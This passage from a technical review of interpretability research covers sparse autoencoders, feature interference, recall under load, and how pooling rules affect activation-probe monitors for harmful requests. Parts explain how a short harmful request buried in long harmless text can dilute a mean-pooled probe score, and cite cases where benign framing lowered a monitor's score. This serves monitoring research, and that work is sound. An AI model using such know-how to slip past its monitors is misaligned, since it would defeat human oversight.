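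Luo and colleagues also tested their SAE on agent transcripts containing prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in text such as emails or web pages. They used only failed attacks, so that no malicious action would reveal the injection. They ran the transcripts through Gemma-2-2B, trained linear probes at the end of the untrusted text, and applied them up to 350 tokens later. Probes on ordinary SAE latents and on fast latents fell towards chance, while a probe on slow latents kept a clearer signal. The experiment measured how long one signal stays readable and did not count active features. The SAE's state also carries the signal forward outside the model, so the model's own vectors may retain less of it.

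*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) reports more direct signs of growth. Lubana and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activation vectors at each position, which is roughly the number of independent coordinates needed to describe how the vectors vary from text to text. This dimension rose steadily with position in two language models but stayed nearly constant in artificial sequences whose statistics didn't change over time. They treat intrinsic dimension as an approximation to the number of concepts, but it could also rise because different texts use a wider range of features at later positions, even if no single vector has more active features.

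They also found that combinations of the previous 500 vectors could account for up to 80% of the variance of the current one. If the variance were equal in all directions, 500 random directions in a layer of width 4,096 would account for only about 12%. Neighbouring positions therefore share much of their content, but the result would be the same whether the set of persistent features grew or stayed constant.

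### What one token holds about earlier characters

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) tested how much of a list a model carries forward. They wrote 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters in four sentences per character. Each description implied one of 15 traits, such as patience. They took an activation vector from a middle layer of Qwen3-32B at every full stop and trained probes on these vectors to predict the traits of all the characters described so far.

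The probes identified the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait with high accuracy. Accuracy dropped for characters further back, except for the first one in the list, whose trait stayed readable far into the text. Late in the list, a token therefore held clearly readable traits for about three of the eight characters.

The model represented the current and previous characters' traits in different directions. With one set of probe weights for all characters, average accuracy was 29.7%, compared with 6.7% for guessing. Two sets raised it to 47.0%, and four to 56.3%. The weights for the current and previous characters were almost uncorrelated (0.11), so a probe for the current character's patience should receive little interference from the previous character's. But using separate directions also makes "this character is patient" and "the previous character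 was patient" two features, so carrying a fact forward can increase the number of active features.

The model could use the copied information only for some purposes. In one experiment, Bogdan and Lindsey took activations from a prompt where Alice is tall and inserted them into a prompt where she is funny. Doing this at Alice's tokens made the model more likely to report that the list included someone tall. Doing it at the tokens for Bob, the next character, had almost no effect, although a probe can decode the previous character's trait there. The model evidently answered by retrieving the trait from Alice's tokens. It did use the copy at Bob's tokens to identify who came after Alice, and used such copies to detect neighbours with opposite traits.

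Many models had difficulty attaching two facts to one token. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", the word "food" completes both facts. Large open models such as Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.3-70B often answered questions about such sentences incorrectly, but most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually answered correctly even when the facts were combined. Bogdan and Lindsey don't know whether these two models put both facts on one token or spread them over neighbouring ones.

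These results suggest that the number of active features doesn't grow with every new item in a list. However, the probes tested only whether one trait per character was linearly readable, and a vector can contain features that a linear probe misses. Also, when the characters in a list are unrelated, the early ones help little in predicting later text, whereas an instruction at the start of an agent's task may matter throughout.

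### Computation density

Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse or Dense?*, measured how much of a model's computation contributes to a prediction. They treated the model as a graph in which each edge carries one update, such as the information that one attention head brings from one earlier token. Their measure, computation density, works as follows:

1. Keep only the edges whose updates exceed a size threshold, and set the others to zero.
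2. Compare the resulting probabilities for the next token with the full model's.
3. Repeat this at 15 thresholds and plot the error against the share of edges kept.
4. Take the area under the curve. It is small if a few edges reproduce the prediction, and large if the prediction depends on nearly all of them.

In a test of the effect of position, five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters continued 660 short prompts by 30 tokens each. Density tended to fall at later positions in three models and changed less in the other two. All five used denser computation to predict rarer words.

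Density doesn't measure how many features are active, because one edge can carry many features and many edges can contribute to the same feature. It is also a share of the graph's edges, and the graph grows with the text. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of attention edges, so a model could use more edges at later positions even if its density halved. The prompts had only 10 to 15 words, so the results cover texts of around 50 tokens and may not apply to long transcripts.

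### Counting active latents in longer texts

He, Shu and colleagues (2024) made the most direct measurement in *Llama Scope*, a set of 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, the model whose width the running example uses. They trained the SAEs with TopK, then replaced the fixed budget with a threshold so that the number of active latents could vary between tokens. The training texts had at most 1,024 tokens. On test texts of 8,192 tokens, the average number of active latents rose from 50 to 55 by the last 1,024 tokens, and the reconstruction error rose by 12%.

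An increase from 50 to 55 active features would make little difference to a probe. In the running example, it raises the typical interference by 5% and a single probe's false positive rate from 0.0003% to 0.0008%. If the true counts were twice as high, going from 100 to 110 would raise the rate from 0.07% to 0.11%.

The true increase could be larger than 10%, since the higher reconstruction error may mean that the SAEs missed some features at late positions. It could also be smaller, because the SAEs weren't trained on positions beyond 1,024 and may have activated the wrong latents there. The kind of text may matter too. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found averages of only 29 to 35 active latents when they ran six SAEs from the same set on Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. Those passages differed from He and colleagues' texts in more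 than length, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length.

*Gemma Scope* (2024), a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, reports reconstruction error at each position, which is indirect evidence of how many features are active. The error for attention layer outputs rose at first but was almost flat after 100 tokens. The error for feed-forward layer outputs peaked around the tenth token and then fell slightly. Neither pattern suggests that the number of active features grows steadily with position, but each of these outputs is only part of what a layer adds to the full activation vector.

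No one seems to have published a count of active latents by position in agent transcripts. The small increase seen in ordinary text may not carry over, because agent transcripts switch between code, messages and tool results, and early instructions stay relevant for a long time.

### Why the count is hard to measure

A TopK SAE activates the same number of latents at every token, so counting them doesn't measure how many features are active. Llama Scope uses a threshold that lets the count vary between tokens, but He and colleagues chose the average count in advance. Their SAEs can therefore show whether the count changes with position, but not the true number of active features.

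Performance tests don't clearly identify the right budget either. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which introduced TopK SAEs, larger budgets improved the recovery of known features but made simple explanations of the latents less accurate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that a correct budget exists and that an SAE mixes features if its budget is too low or too high. They found that most commonly used SAEs have too few active latents, which suggests that the true number of active features is higher than the number of active latents in those SAEs.

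Some latents, called dense latents, are active on a large share of tokens, whatever the text is about. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. When they removed these latents' directions from the activations and trained a new SAE, it learned almost no dense latents. Removing the directions of as many ordinary latents didn't have this effect, so dense latents seem to reflect something real in the model.

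These latents can still make a count of active features misleading. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text, so their activity changes with position even if the number of concepts doesn't. Many come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so the SAE uses two latents for one quantity that can be positive or negative.

Other dense latents stay active over long stretches of text and seem to represent its current topic. Sun and colleagues steered the model along these latents' directions and asked another model which latent's examples each completion resembled. The answer was unclear for 2% to 5% of completions when the examples came from the same text, and for 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. If one latent can represent different concepts in different texts, the number of active latents may stay the same when the topic changes.

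**Massive activations.** At a few tokens, often including the first, some dimensions have extremely large values, which can put most of a layer's variance along one direction. Delisle and Tan found that at such tokens in three models, SAEs with a budget of 64 active latents used about 63 of them on this direction alone. Counting those latents would give almost no information about how many concepts were present.

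Massive activations also distort comparisons between context lengths, so a rise in reconstruction error on longer texts may not mean that those texts activate more features than the SAE can represent. Delisle and Tan tested a released SAE for Pythia-160M, with a fixed budget of 32, on passages of different lengths. The table shows the share of variance that the SAE failed to explain.

| Passage length (tokens) | Variance along the dominant direction | Total error | Error outside that direction |
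|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 88% | 0.024 | 0.194 |
| 512 | 67% | 0.063 | 0.189 |
| 2,049 | 33% | 0.119 | 0.178 |

The total error rose fivefold, but the error outside the dominant direction fell by 8%. SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so total error looks low when that direction accounts for most of the variance. The direction's share of the variance probably falls in longer passages because a passage of any length has only a few tokens with massive activations.

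If many more features were active in the longer passages, 32 latents should have left more of the remaining variance unexplained. The table is therefore weak evidence against a steep rise in the number of active features, though it comes from one small model and averages over all positions.

**The size of the dictionary.** A sentence about John Coltrane might activate a single feature for Coltrane, or separate features for music, jazz and Coltrane. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found the three-level hierarchy in an SAE with 131,072 latents (*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 2026). They trained SAEs of nine sizes, starting at 512 latents, and raised the budget from 32 to 128 as the size increased.

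Small dictionaries can merge features that often occur together into a single latent. At intermediate sizes, a broad feature may disappear and be replaced by several narrower ones, then return alongside them in a larger dictionary. One such feature, for words beginning with "a", no longer disappeared when the researchers gave the smaller SAEs the largest budget. The budget can therefore affect which features an SAE finds, as well as how many are active.

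However, the features aren't arbitrary. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had close matches in every larger SAE. Peng and colleagues also prove that the number of active features can have a definite meaning if a model builds its vectors from a fixed set of "atomic" features, with at most k active at once and enough variety in how they combine. In that case, no other well-behaved dictionary can describe every vector exactly while always using fewer than k features, and any dictionary with fewer features in total must sometimes use at least 2k at once. It is still uncertain whether language models have such atomic features, and the experiments used embedding models, which produce one vector for a whole text instead of one for each token.

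## Measured interference and recall under load

Without a count of the features active at each token, researchers have to look for interference through its effects. Some studies measure how strongly the representations of particular concepts overlap, then check whether the model makes more mistakes when combining the concepts that overlap most. Others keep adding facts to a prompt and record when the model starts to confuse them.

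### Predicting errors from overlap

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, tried to predict which combinations of concepts a model would get wrong before testing it on any of them. A developer could then write test questions for the riskiest combinations first. Their method scores a combination in three steps:

1. Estimate one or more directions for each concept, using the model's activation vectors on examples of that concept.
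2. For each direction, add up the sizes of its overlaps with all the other directions in the combination, ignoring their signs, and divide by the total number of directions.
3. Take the largest result as the score.

Because of the division in step 2, the score measures how strongly the concepts overlap and barely depends on how many there are. If every pair has an overlap of 0.3, three directions score 0.20 and nine score 0.27. Without the division, they would score 0.6 and 2.4. Lu and colleagues divide so that a combination can't score high merely by having many parts. Their results are therefore evidence about overlap rather than density.

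Compressed sensing suggests that overlap needn't cause errors at all, since a good enough decoder can recover the features exactly. Lu and colleagues argue that a model's own decoding is probably imperfect. Suppose each probe that the model uses internally differs from the ideal one by a vector of length at most η. The extra error in a reading is then at most η times the length of the activation vector, and directions that partly agree add up to a longer vector. If k features are active with a value of 1, and every pair has an overlap of c, the squared length is

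k + k(k − 1)c

With an overlap of 0.1, two active features produce a vector 5% longer than they would without overlap, and 100 produce one 3.3 times as long. Under this bound, overlap does far more damage when many features are active, but none of the tests checks that prediction.

The first test used SCAN, an artificial language in which a model must turn a command such as "jump twice" into a sequence of actions. Lu and colleagues trained small transformers with widths from 8 to 64 on between 4% and 80% of the distinct commands, then tested them on new combinations of familiar words. In all 13 settings where the models were neither nearly perfect nor nearly always wrong, commands with higher scores failed more often, with correlations between score and correctness from −0.04 to −0.28. In 11 of these settings, the score predicted errors better than the training frequency of the words or of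 their pairings did. The pattern generally held among commands with the same number of concepts, though less clearly for those with only two.

The second test used two-hop questions, such as "When was the author of *1984* born?" Lu and colleagues kept only questions where the model could answer both parts separately (who wrote the book, and when George Orwell was born). They took one activation vector from each part and used the overlap between the two vectors to predict whether the model would fail on the full question.

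The third test covered factual recall in ten languages other than English. The score compared the activation vector for the English version of a question with a set of directions typical of text in the other language, so computing it did not require translating the question.

The table shows how well the score ranked examples by risk of failure. If someone checks the examples in order from the highest score down, PR-AUC is roughly the average share of failures among those checked so far. A random ranking would have a PR-AUC equal to the overall failure rate.

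| Test | Model | Failure rate | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 4% of commands in training | Width 12 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| SCAN, 16% of commands in training | Width 8 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Two-hop questions | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Two-hop questions | OLMo-7B | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Two-hop questions | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Facts in Dutch | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Facts in Korean | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.71 | 0.77 |
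| Facts in Chinese | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.24 | 0.23 |

On Llama-3.2-3B, the improvement over a random ranking was largest for Dutch and smallest for Korean. On two further models, the score beat a random ranking in 19 of 20 model-language pairs. The exception was Chinese on Qwen2.5-14B, perhaps because that model learned many facts directly in Chinese and can recall them without combining an English fact with a second language.

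### How much the correlations show

The score is useful for choosing test questions, but it doesn't explain most errors. On two-hop questions, its correlation with correctness was −0.21 for Llama-3.2-3B, so it accounts for about 4% of the variation between questions. Lu and colleagues also report correlations of about 0.9 on two other models, but those use accuracy averaged over groups of questions, and averaging removes most of the variation between individual questions.

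The result also depends on subtracting the average activation vector of each cluster of similar prompts before computing overlaps. Without this step, the correlation on two-hop questions reversed to +0.18, so greater overlap went with fewer errors. Lu and colleagues attribute the reversal to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Question types differed in their typical scores and accuracy, which hid the negative relationship within each type. That explanation fits their data, but it means the raw cosine between two activation vectors is a poor guide to interference.

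These results are all correlations, since Lu and colleagues didn't change any overlaps to see whether the errors changed. Concepts with similar representations are often similar in other ways, and a model might confuse them for reasons unrelated to superposition. As a partial control, Lu and colleagues took 75 SCAN models that differed only in their random seed and predicted each model's errors from the overlaps in each of the 75. If each model's own layout caused its errors, its own overlaps should usually predict them best. On average, they ranked 42nd from the bottom, compared with 38th by chance. The difference was statistically significant but small, so most of the score's success could come from what the models had in common, including their training data.

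The two-hop questions with the highest scores weren't quite the hardest for OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong overlap sometimes helps, as it did for "December" and "Christmas" in Prieto and colleagues' networks.

### Steering with unrelated features

Steering experiments come closer to a causal test because they change one feature and record what else changes. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested pairs of SAE latents with largely unrelated descriptions but overlapping directions. They steered two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, along one latent's direction and measured how far the next-token predictions moved towards words associated with the other.

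The effect grew with the overlap, even after the researchers controlled for similarity of meaning. Part of this is geometry, since a step along one direction is also a partial step along any direction that overlaps with it. But the model's output also shifted accordingly, so the overlap isn't merely an artefact of how the SAE describes the activations. The effect was much weaker in GPT-2 Small than in Pythia-70M.

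Gong and colleagues also steered with gradients that relate a layer's activations to the words that activate a latent most strongly. This had about ten times the effect, but the effect hardly depended on the overlap between latents. Steering towards a target through its own words worked less well than steering through the words of overlapping latents. Overlap between SAE directions therefore explains only some of the ways one concept can affect another.

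They then tested larger models, using pairs of unrelated latents that overlapped in both small models. They steered Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B with gradients from words that activated one latent in a pair. After they tuned the strength, this raised the presence of words linked to the other latent among the ten most likely next tokens in over 95% of cases for types such as places, names and emotions. This is weak evidence about overlap, since the effect of gradient steering hardly depended on overlap in the small models. In a second test, they put text snippets that activated one latent in front of prompts and checked whether words linked to the other entered the model's 30 most likely next tokens. On Llama-3.1-70B, place names did so 28.2% of the time after text from strongly overlapping latents and 24.5% after random text. For science words on Gemma-2-9B, the figures were nearly the same,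 at 20.4% and 20.2%. For numbers on Llama-3.1-8B, text from weakly overlapping latents worked slightly better than text from strongly overlapping ones. Several other types of word showed no clear transfer in this test, so the overlaps in small models are at best a partial guide to larger ones.

Some of the supposedly unrelated pairs may also have hidden connections. Gong and colleagues asked a language model whether a strongly overlapping pair or a weakly overlapping pair with equally dissimilar descriptions was more closely related. It chose the strongly overlapping pair 64% of the time.

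These experiments concern strong overlaps between two features, while the worry about dense contexts is mostly about many weak ones. Pythia-70M has a width of 512, so two random directions typically overlap by about 0.04, but the most strongly overlapping group in the study had overlaps above 0.4. By the √(k/d) law, 100 active features in the running example typically shift a reading by 0.16. A single active feature with an overlap of 0.4 shifts it by 0.4, so a monitor could fail even on a short, simple text if the text contains a concept whose feature overlaps strongly with the monitored one.

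### Concepts that interfere little

Other concepts seem easy to change separately. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, trained SAEs on Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B and looked for latents that represent grammatical properties such as tense, gender and number across 23 languages. They report that changing these latents during translation could alter one grammatical property with few side effects on others.

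On average, two grammatical values, such as past tense and plural number, shared 13.9% of their multilingual latents. Masculine gender and singular number shared 40.6%, probably because many languages express them in a single word, as French does with "il". These percentages measure shared latents, so they aren't comparable with Lu and colleagues' scores, which measure angles between directions. Grammatical properties may also be an easy case, because almost every sentence has several of them, and in Elhage and colleagues' toy models, features that often appeared together ended up nearly at right angles.

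In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) took an SAE with 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B and continued training it with a penalty on the squared overlaps between its directions. They then placed it in the middle of the model, so that all information had to pass through it, and fine-tuned the model around it on mathematics problems.

To test for interference, researchers found 12 latents that represented male first names. In each of 30 word problems about a man, they switched off the latent for his name and switched on another. Ideally, the model would use the new name and still solve the problem. Without the penalty, the new name appeared in 62.2% of the 3,960 answers. With the strongest penalty, it appeared in 74.9%, and the model solved the problems about as often as before.

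Success at swapping names rose steadily with the penalty, but two broader measures of side effects were less consistent. One compared the wording of the answers before and after the swap, and the other compared the latents they activated. Both improved under the strongest penalty but were worse under the two weaker penalties than with no penalty. The penalty may have changed which features the SAE learned as well as the angles between them.

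This is the best evidence here that reducing overlap makes one feature easier to change without disturbing others. Accuracy on ordinary mathematics problems was about the same with and without the penalty, so the result doesn't show that overlap was limiting the model's performance.

Miller and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how far an intervention's result can differ from the ideal one. For a dictionary of a given size, it is proportional to

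μ(kσ² + δ²)

where μ is the average squared overlap, k is the number of active features, σ² is the variance of their values and δ is the size of the change. The first part, μkσ², is interference from features that were already active, and it has the same form as the variance behind the √(k/d) law. Overlap and load multiply each other here, as they do in Lu and colleagues' bound. In the experiments, however, the SAE always kept 20 latents active, so only the overlap varied.

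### Recall as the number of facts grows

Load has been easier to vary in tests of memory than in tests of features. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026), Ravulapalli and Chadha measured how many pairings a model can keep apart. Each prompt lists K names with a task for each, sometimes followed by unrelated filler, and ends with a question about one name's task. The model is correct if it gives that task a higher probability than any other possible task.

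They recorded recall for 12 models of up to 3 billion parameters, with K as high as 64. From each curve they calculated K₅₀, the number of pairs at which recall has fallen halfway from its level with a single pair to chance. Across the 11 models whose K₅₀ lay within the tested range, it grew with the number of parameters N as

K₅₀ = cN^0.82

where c is a constant. Doubling a model's size therefore multiplies K₅₀ by about 1.8. The models come from only four families, and the uncertainty range for the exponent is 0.67 to 1.25.

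A wider but coarser comparison covered models of up to 12 billion parameters. Among the 29 models that could recall at least one pair, recall first fell below the halfway point at loads of 3 to 24 pairs, with 24 being the most the test could measure. The median threshold was 3 pairs for models trained with older methods and 16 for those trained with newer ones. Size made little difference within the older Pythia family, whose thresholds stayed between 3 and 6 pairs from 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

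Interference within a single activation vector doesn't explain these patterns well. Under the √(k/d) law, the number of features that can be active at a fixed probe error rate grows in proportion to the width. OPT-1.3B has about ten times as many parameters as OPT-125M and is 2.7 times as wide. But the fitted formula implies that K₅₀ rises nearly sevenfold between them, or nearly fivefold at the lowest exponent in the uncertainty range. Conversely, the largest Pythia model is five times as wide as the 410-million-parameter one, yet its threshold is almost the same. Larger models also have more layers and attention heads, and training seems to affect how well a model uses them.

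K is the number of pairs in the prompt, not the number of features active in one vector. Late in Bogdan and Lindsey's lists of eight characters, a token held clearly readable traits for only about three of them, so a prompt with 50 pairs needn't produce any vector that holds all 50.

In *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that pretrained models get worse at working-memory tasks as the load increases, but that a transformer with only two layers can learn to solve them perfectly. This is a reason to doubt that the limit is built into the architecture.

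### More facts or more text

A prompt with more pairs is also longer, and the pair being asked about may be further from the question. Ravulapalli and Chadha acknowledge that their formula doesn't separate these effects. Length can reduce recall even without extra pairs. In their tests, adding 256 tokens of unrelated text lowered recall of a single pair by a median of 14 percentage points, and by 54 points in the worst case. With eight pairs, the added text lowered median recall from 54% to 20%.

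The filler seemed to make all recall less reliable without much changing how quickly recall fell as pairs were added. When the researchers measured K₅₀ against the model's single-pair recall without filler, adding filler reduced K₅₀ to a median of 54% of its original value. When they measured it against single-pair recall with the same filler, the median was 96%. A reader who saw only the first figure could mistake a general loss of reliability for a smaller memory.

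Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, held length fixed more directly. They studied how models answer questions about lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", and distinguished three ways of finding the answer:

- **Positional:** find the place of the relevant statement in the list, such as second, and take the answer from there.
- **Lexical:** find the statement that contains the name in the question.
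- **Reflexive:** follow a pointer to the answer word itself.

To find out whether a model used position, the name or the pointer, researchers ran it on a second list in which Ann comes second and loves pie, and asked what Ann loves. They then copied the activation vector at the last token into a run on the original list. A model that relies on position should answer "jam", the second item in the original list. One that relies on the name should answer "ale", and one that relies on the pointer should answer "pie".

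In a list of 20 statements, position determined the answer near the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. There, the model relied more on the other two mechanisms, and positional information often led it to a neighbouring statement. In tests on two of the nine models, the positional mechanism became less reliable in the middle as the list grew from 3 to 20 statements.

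To separate the effect of the number of statements from that of length, Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded the shorter lists with neutral sentences until they were as long as the 20-statement list. Each padded list behaved much like the unpadded list with the same number of statements, so the number of entities mattered more than the amount of text.

That control covers only modest lengths. When the researchers added up to 10,000 tokens of filler to a list, the lexical mechanism weakened, and positional information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first statement. The control measured how the model finds answers, not its error rate. It still shows that adding items can change a model's behaviour in a way that padding alone does not.

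Repeatedly changing a fact also makes its current value harder for models to recall. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), Wang and Sun gave models a series of new values for the same keys, then asked for the current value of each key. Accuracy fell by a roughly constant amount each time the number of interfering updates doubled, in models from 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters. The decline didn't depend on the total length of the input. An agent transcript in which a file, price or plan changes many times could cause the same difficulty.

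### Whether load causes errors through overlap

One group of these studies gives evidence that overlap matters and the other that load matters, but neither shows that a heavier load causes errors through overlap between active features. The number of items could instead affect how the model searches its context. A model looking up one fact among 50 has to select the right position from many similar ones, and it can select the wrong one even if no single activation vector has many active features.

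Some recall errors look like failures to select the right value from the prompt. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) classifies the mistakes of 54 models on prompts that repeatedly update a key's value. When earlier values interfered with recall of a later one, 56% of the errors were earlier values for the same key, and only 0.2% were values that appeared nowhere in the prompt. The models usually returned a value from the wrong place in the prompt or no value at all. Overlap between the representations of old and new values could also produce these mistakes, so the pattern fits both explanations.

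Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained linear probes to identify a statement's place in the list from the model's activation vectors, and the probes became less accurate as the list grew. This may link load to geometry, though some of the decline is unavoidable because choosing among 20 places is harder than choosing among five. The overlap is also between the vectors of different statements, which the model might confuse when it looks for the right one, not between features active in the same vector.

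Ravulapalli and Chadha come closest to testing both load and overlap. Their models with less overlap between the vectors for different names tended to handle more pairs. But newer models had both less overlap and better recall, and many of the models belonged to the same families, so this comparison can't show that less overlap caused the better recall.

Ravulapalli and Chadha then tried to predict individual errors within seven models. A pair's place in the list predicted errors with an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.84. Adding the overlap between name vectors improved the AUROC by less than 0.005 in every model. When a model gave the wrong task, it chose the one belonging to the most strongly overlapping name in 12% to 19% of cases, compared with 20% by chance. They conclude that their geometric measurements don't establish a mechanism.

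This is only weak evidence against interference, because the vectors were measured at the names, before the model had read the tasks, and so couldn't contain the pairings. In a separate check on four models, probes at the names identified the tasks no better than chance. At the question, probes on five models identified the retrieved task 51% to 86% of the time, so measurements there would be a better test. Recall alone can't settle the question either, because a model gives the same wrong answers whether it has lost a fact or has kept it but can't retrieve it.

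No published study seems to vary both load and overlap in a language model while holding prompt length and position fixed. Such a study could use prompts with 5 or 50 pairs, padded to the same length, with the relevant pair always in the same place. At each load, it would compare tasks whose directions overlap strongly with tasks whose directions barely overlap, measuring overlap at the token where the model answers. If load causes errors through overlap, the difference in errors between the two groups of tasks should be much larger with 50 pairs than with 5. Researchers could also give the same prompts to models trained with and without Miller and colleagues' penalty, which could make the test more convincing by changing the overlaps directly.

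## Pooling probe scores over long inputs

A probe scores one token at a time, but a monitor needs a single score for a whole input, such as a user's request or an agent's transcript. A pooling rule combines the token scores into that single score. The rule can make a monitor fail on long inputs even if the probe works well on every activation vector. Pooling can also create interference that isn't present in any single vector.

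### Pooling rules

Suppose an input has n tokens with activation vectors x₁ to xₙ, and a linear probe gives them the scores s₁ to sₙ. These are the main rules:

| Rule | Score for the whole input |
|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n |
| Maximum | the largest sⱼ |
| Softmax | Σ e^(φsⱼ)sⱼ / Σ e^(φsⱼ) |
| Attention | Σ e^(q·xⱼ)(v·xⱼ) / Σ e^(q·xⱼ) |
| Rolling window | the largest mean of L consecutive scores |
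| Moving average | the largest mⱼ, where mⱼ = αsⱼ + (1 − α)mⱼ₋₁ |

Softmax pooling gives more weight to tokens with higher scores. It equals the mean when φ is 0 and approaches the maximum as φ grows. Attention pooling uses two learned vectors, v to score each token and q to determine how much that token counts. In the moving average, α sets how quickly the influence of earlier tokens fades. When α is 0.5, their influence halves with every new token.

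No rule is best for every task. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared most of these rules on requests where a bad answer could cause serious harm. Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best overall, probably because the stakes of a request often depend on all of its words. The maximum and rolling windows nearly matched them on one medical dataset, where a few specific words may have been enough to show the stakes.

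The best-performing rules can also miss a harmful request among harmless text. McKenzie and colleagues found that the attention probe's score could fall when a prompt asked first for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona and then for instructions on harassing people. In another prompt, the word "jammer" had a high score, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the prompt as low-stakes.

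### How a mean hides a short signal

If a share f of the tokens has an average score of h and the rest have an average of g, the mean is

g + f(h − g)

Suppose probe scores average −2 on harmless tokens and 4 on harmful tokens, and the monitor flags any input with a mean score above 0. A harmful request of 50 tokens scores 4 on its own, but the monitor misses it once the whole input reaches 150 tokens. In an input of 900,000 tokens, the request raises the mean from −2 to only −1.9997.

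Lowering the threshold for long inputs has limited benefit because the request's effect on the mean shrinks faster than the random variation does. If single scores are independent and have a standard deviation of 2, the mean of n scores has a standard deviation of 2/√n, while the request raises the mean by 300/n. With 1,000 tokens, the increase is 4.7 standard deviations, so a suitable threshold would detect it easily. With 100,000 tokens, it is only 0.47 standard deviations. Documents also differ in their average scores for reasons unrelated to harm, and longer inputs don't remove those differences.

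For a linear probe, averaging the scores gives the same result as averaging the vectors first. If b is the probe vector,

(b·x₁ + … + b·xₙ)/n = b·(x₁ + … + xₙ)/n

The averaged vector holds the concepts of the whole input in superposition. A feature with a value of 1 at a fraction f of the tokens, and 0 at the rest, has a value of f in the average. The averaged vector therefore has as many active features as there are different features in the whole input, even if each token has only a few.

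In the running example, suppose 100 features are active at each token, but the set changes along the text, so that 10,000 features are each active at 1% of the tokens. Each then has a value of 0.01 in the averaged vector. By the √(k/d) law, their interference has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √(10,000/4,096), or 0.0156. At any token where the monitored feature is active, it raises the reading by 1, which is 6.4 standard deviations of that token's interference. If it is also active at 1% of the tokens, it raises the averaged reading by 0.01, which is only 0.64 standard deviations and too little to detect reliably.

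The dense context does cause interference here, but only because the monitor's designer chose to average. The individual vectors still contain the information. Applying a nonlinear function such as a ReLU to each token's score before averaging breaks the equality and can remove small errors, but the mean still dilutes a short signal.

### How a maximum multiplies false positives

A maximum keeps a high score however long the input is, but every harmless stretch of text is another chance for a false positive. If a monitor checks N windows, each with an independent false positive rate of p, the chance that at least one triggers an alarm is

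1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

| Windows | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 402 | 98% | 33% | 3.9% |
| 4,020 | 100% | 98% | 33% |

A short agent transcript of 4,020 tokens contains 402 non-overlapping ten-token windows. A probe with a 1% false positive rate per window would flag 98% of harmless transcripts of that length.

Windows from the same document usually resemble one another, so their errors aren't independent. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that if each of N windows has a false positive rate of p, the rate for the whole input can be anywhere from p to Np, capped at 100%. For ten windows at 5% each, independence would give 40%, but the actual rate could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. The per-window rate alone therefore can't show how often a monitor will wrongly flag whole transcripts.

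A higher threshold can offset the extra chances of a false positive. To flag only 1% of harmless inputs with 402 independent windows, the false positive rate per window must be about 1 in 40,000. If scores are normally distributed, this requires raising the threshold from 2.3 to 4.1 standard deviations. For 900,000 tokens scored separately, the threshold is 5.6 standard deviations. In the running example with 100 active features, a feature present at a single token would cross that threshold about 79% of the time. If random interference were the only source of error, taking the maximum score could therefore work even for very long inputs.

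Probe scores on real text include more extreme values than a normal distribution would. A harmless codebase may contain a security test or a comment describing an exploit, and a probe for cyberattacks may score that passage as highly as a real request. Longer inputs are more likely to contain such a passage, and a threshold high enough to exclude it would also miss many real attacks.

Averaging scores over a rolling window is a compromise. A ten-token window reduces the random variation of independent scores by a factor of about three, so one odd token is less likely to cause an alarm. It also shrinks a signal that lasts for a single token to a tenth of its size, however long the input is.

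### Probes for cyberattacks in Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested these rules on some of the longest inputs that a language model accepts. They built probes that use the activations of one middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short inputs.

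The long harmless inputs started as ordinary coding requests. The researchers added related code repositories until the inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They built the long harmful inputs similarly, placing a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

They trained each kind of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. They also used that data, which contained no long inputs, to set the threshold. False positives on ordinary requests counted ten times as much as missed attacks.

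In the table, "maximum" means that a probe adds up the highest score from each of its several scoring vectors, called heads. "Rolling window" means the highest attention-weighted average over ten consecutive tokens. All but two of the probes are nonlinear.

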